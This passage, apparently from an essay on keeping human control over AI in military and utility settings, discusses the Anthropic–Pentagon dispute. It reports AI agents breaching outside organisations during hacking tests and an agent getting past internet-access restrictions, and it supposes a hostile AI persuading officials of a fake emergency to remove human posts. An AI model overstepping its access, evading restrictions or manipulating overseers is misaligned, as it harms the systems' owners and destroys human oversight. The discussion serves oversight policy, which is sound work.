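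Anthropic kept its limits but was losing the Pentagon as a customer. Judge Lin's ruling didn't require the Department to keep using Claude, and officials planned to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The Pentagon had alternatives, since PBS reported in February that Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. A government could likewise replace control software that needs an operator's approval with a rival product that doesn't.

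National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let agencies act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A supplier's contract is therefore weak protection for a rule requiring human posts. An act of Congress would be stronger, because a demand for "all lawful purposes" doesn't cover purposes Congress has banned. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon had a fully autonomous weapon it wanted Claude to run.

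### AI agents that broke into outside systems

AI companies had a different kind of crisis that summer. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached several outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

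Both companies paused some of their training for weeks while they tightened their controls. In September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These companies were competing hard and had commercial reasons to continue, but they stopped because they couldn't be sure what their systems would do. If a utility's control software were this unpredictable, the utility would want people who could disconnect it. Installing software that runs each site independently wouldn't help if the utility no longer trusted that software.

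The pauses are limited evidence that people would keep their posts. The summer pauses lasted only weeks and applied to training and tests, while customers kept using models already on sale. A company can delay training its next model much more easily than a country at war can turn off its power stations.

Hegseth issued his ultimatum because of rivalry with other states, and he treated a limit on autonomy as a danger to military operations. The companies that paused did so because of a loss of trust in AI, and they saw autonomy itself as the danger. In a war where AI systems attacked power grids, the government would face both pressures, since it would want faster machines but have less reason to believe its own were safe.

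The government might also be relying on AI to tell it how serious the emergency was. In *AI 2027*, the arms race that leads to the special zones starts with warnings from AI systems that seek more power. A law that let officials suspend required posts in an emergency would give a hostile AI a reason to convince them that there was one. To guard against this, the law could require people to confirm the emergency from evidence that the AI had not supplied or interpreted.
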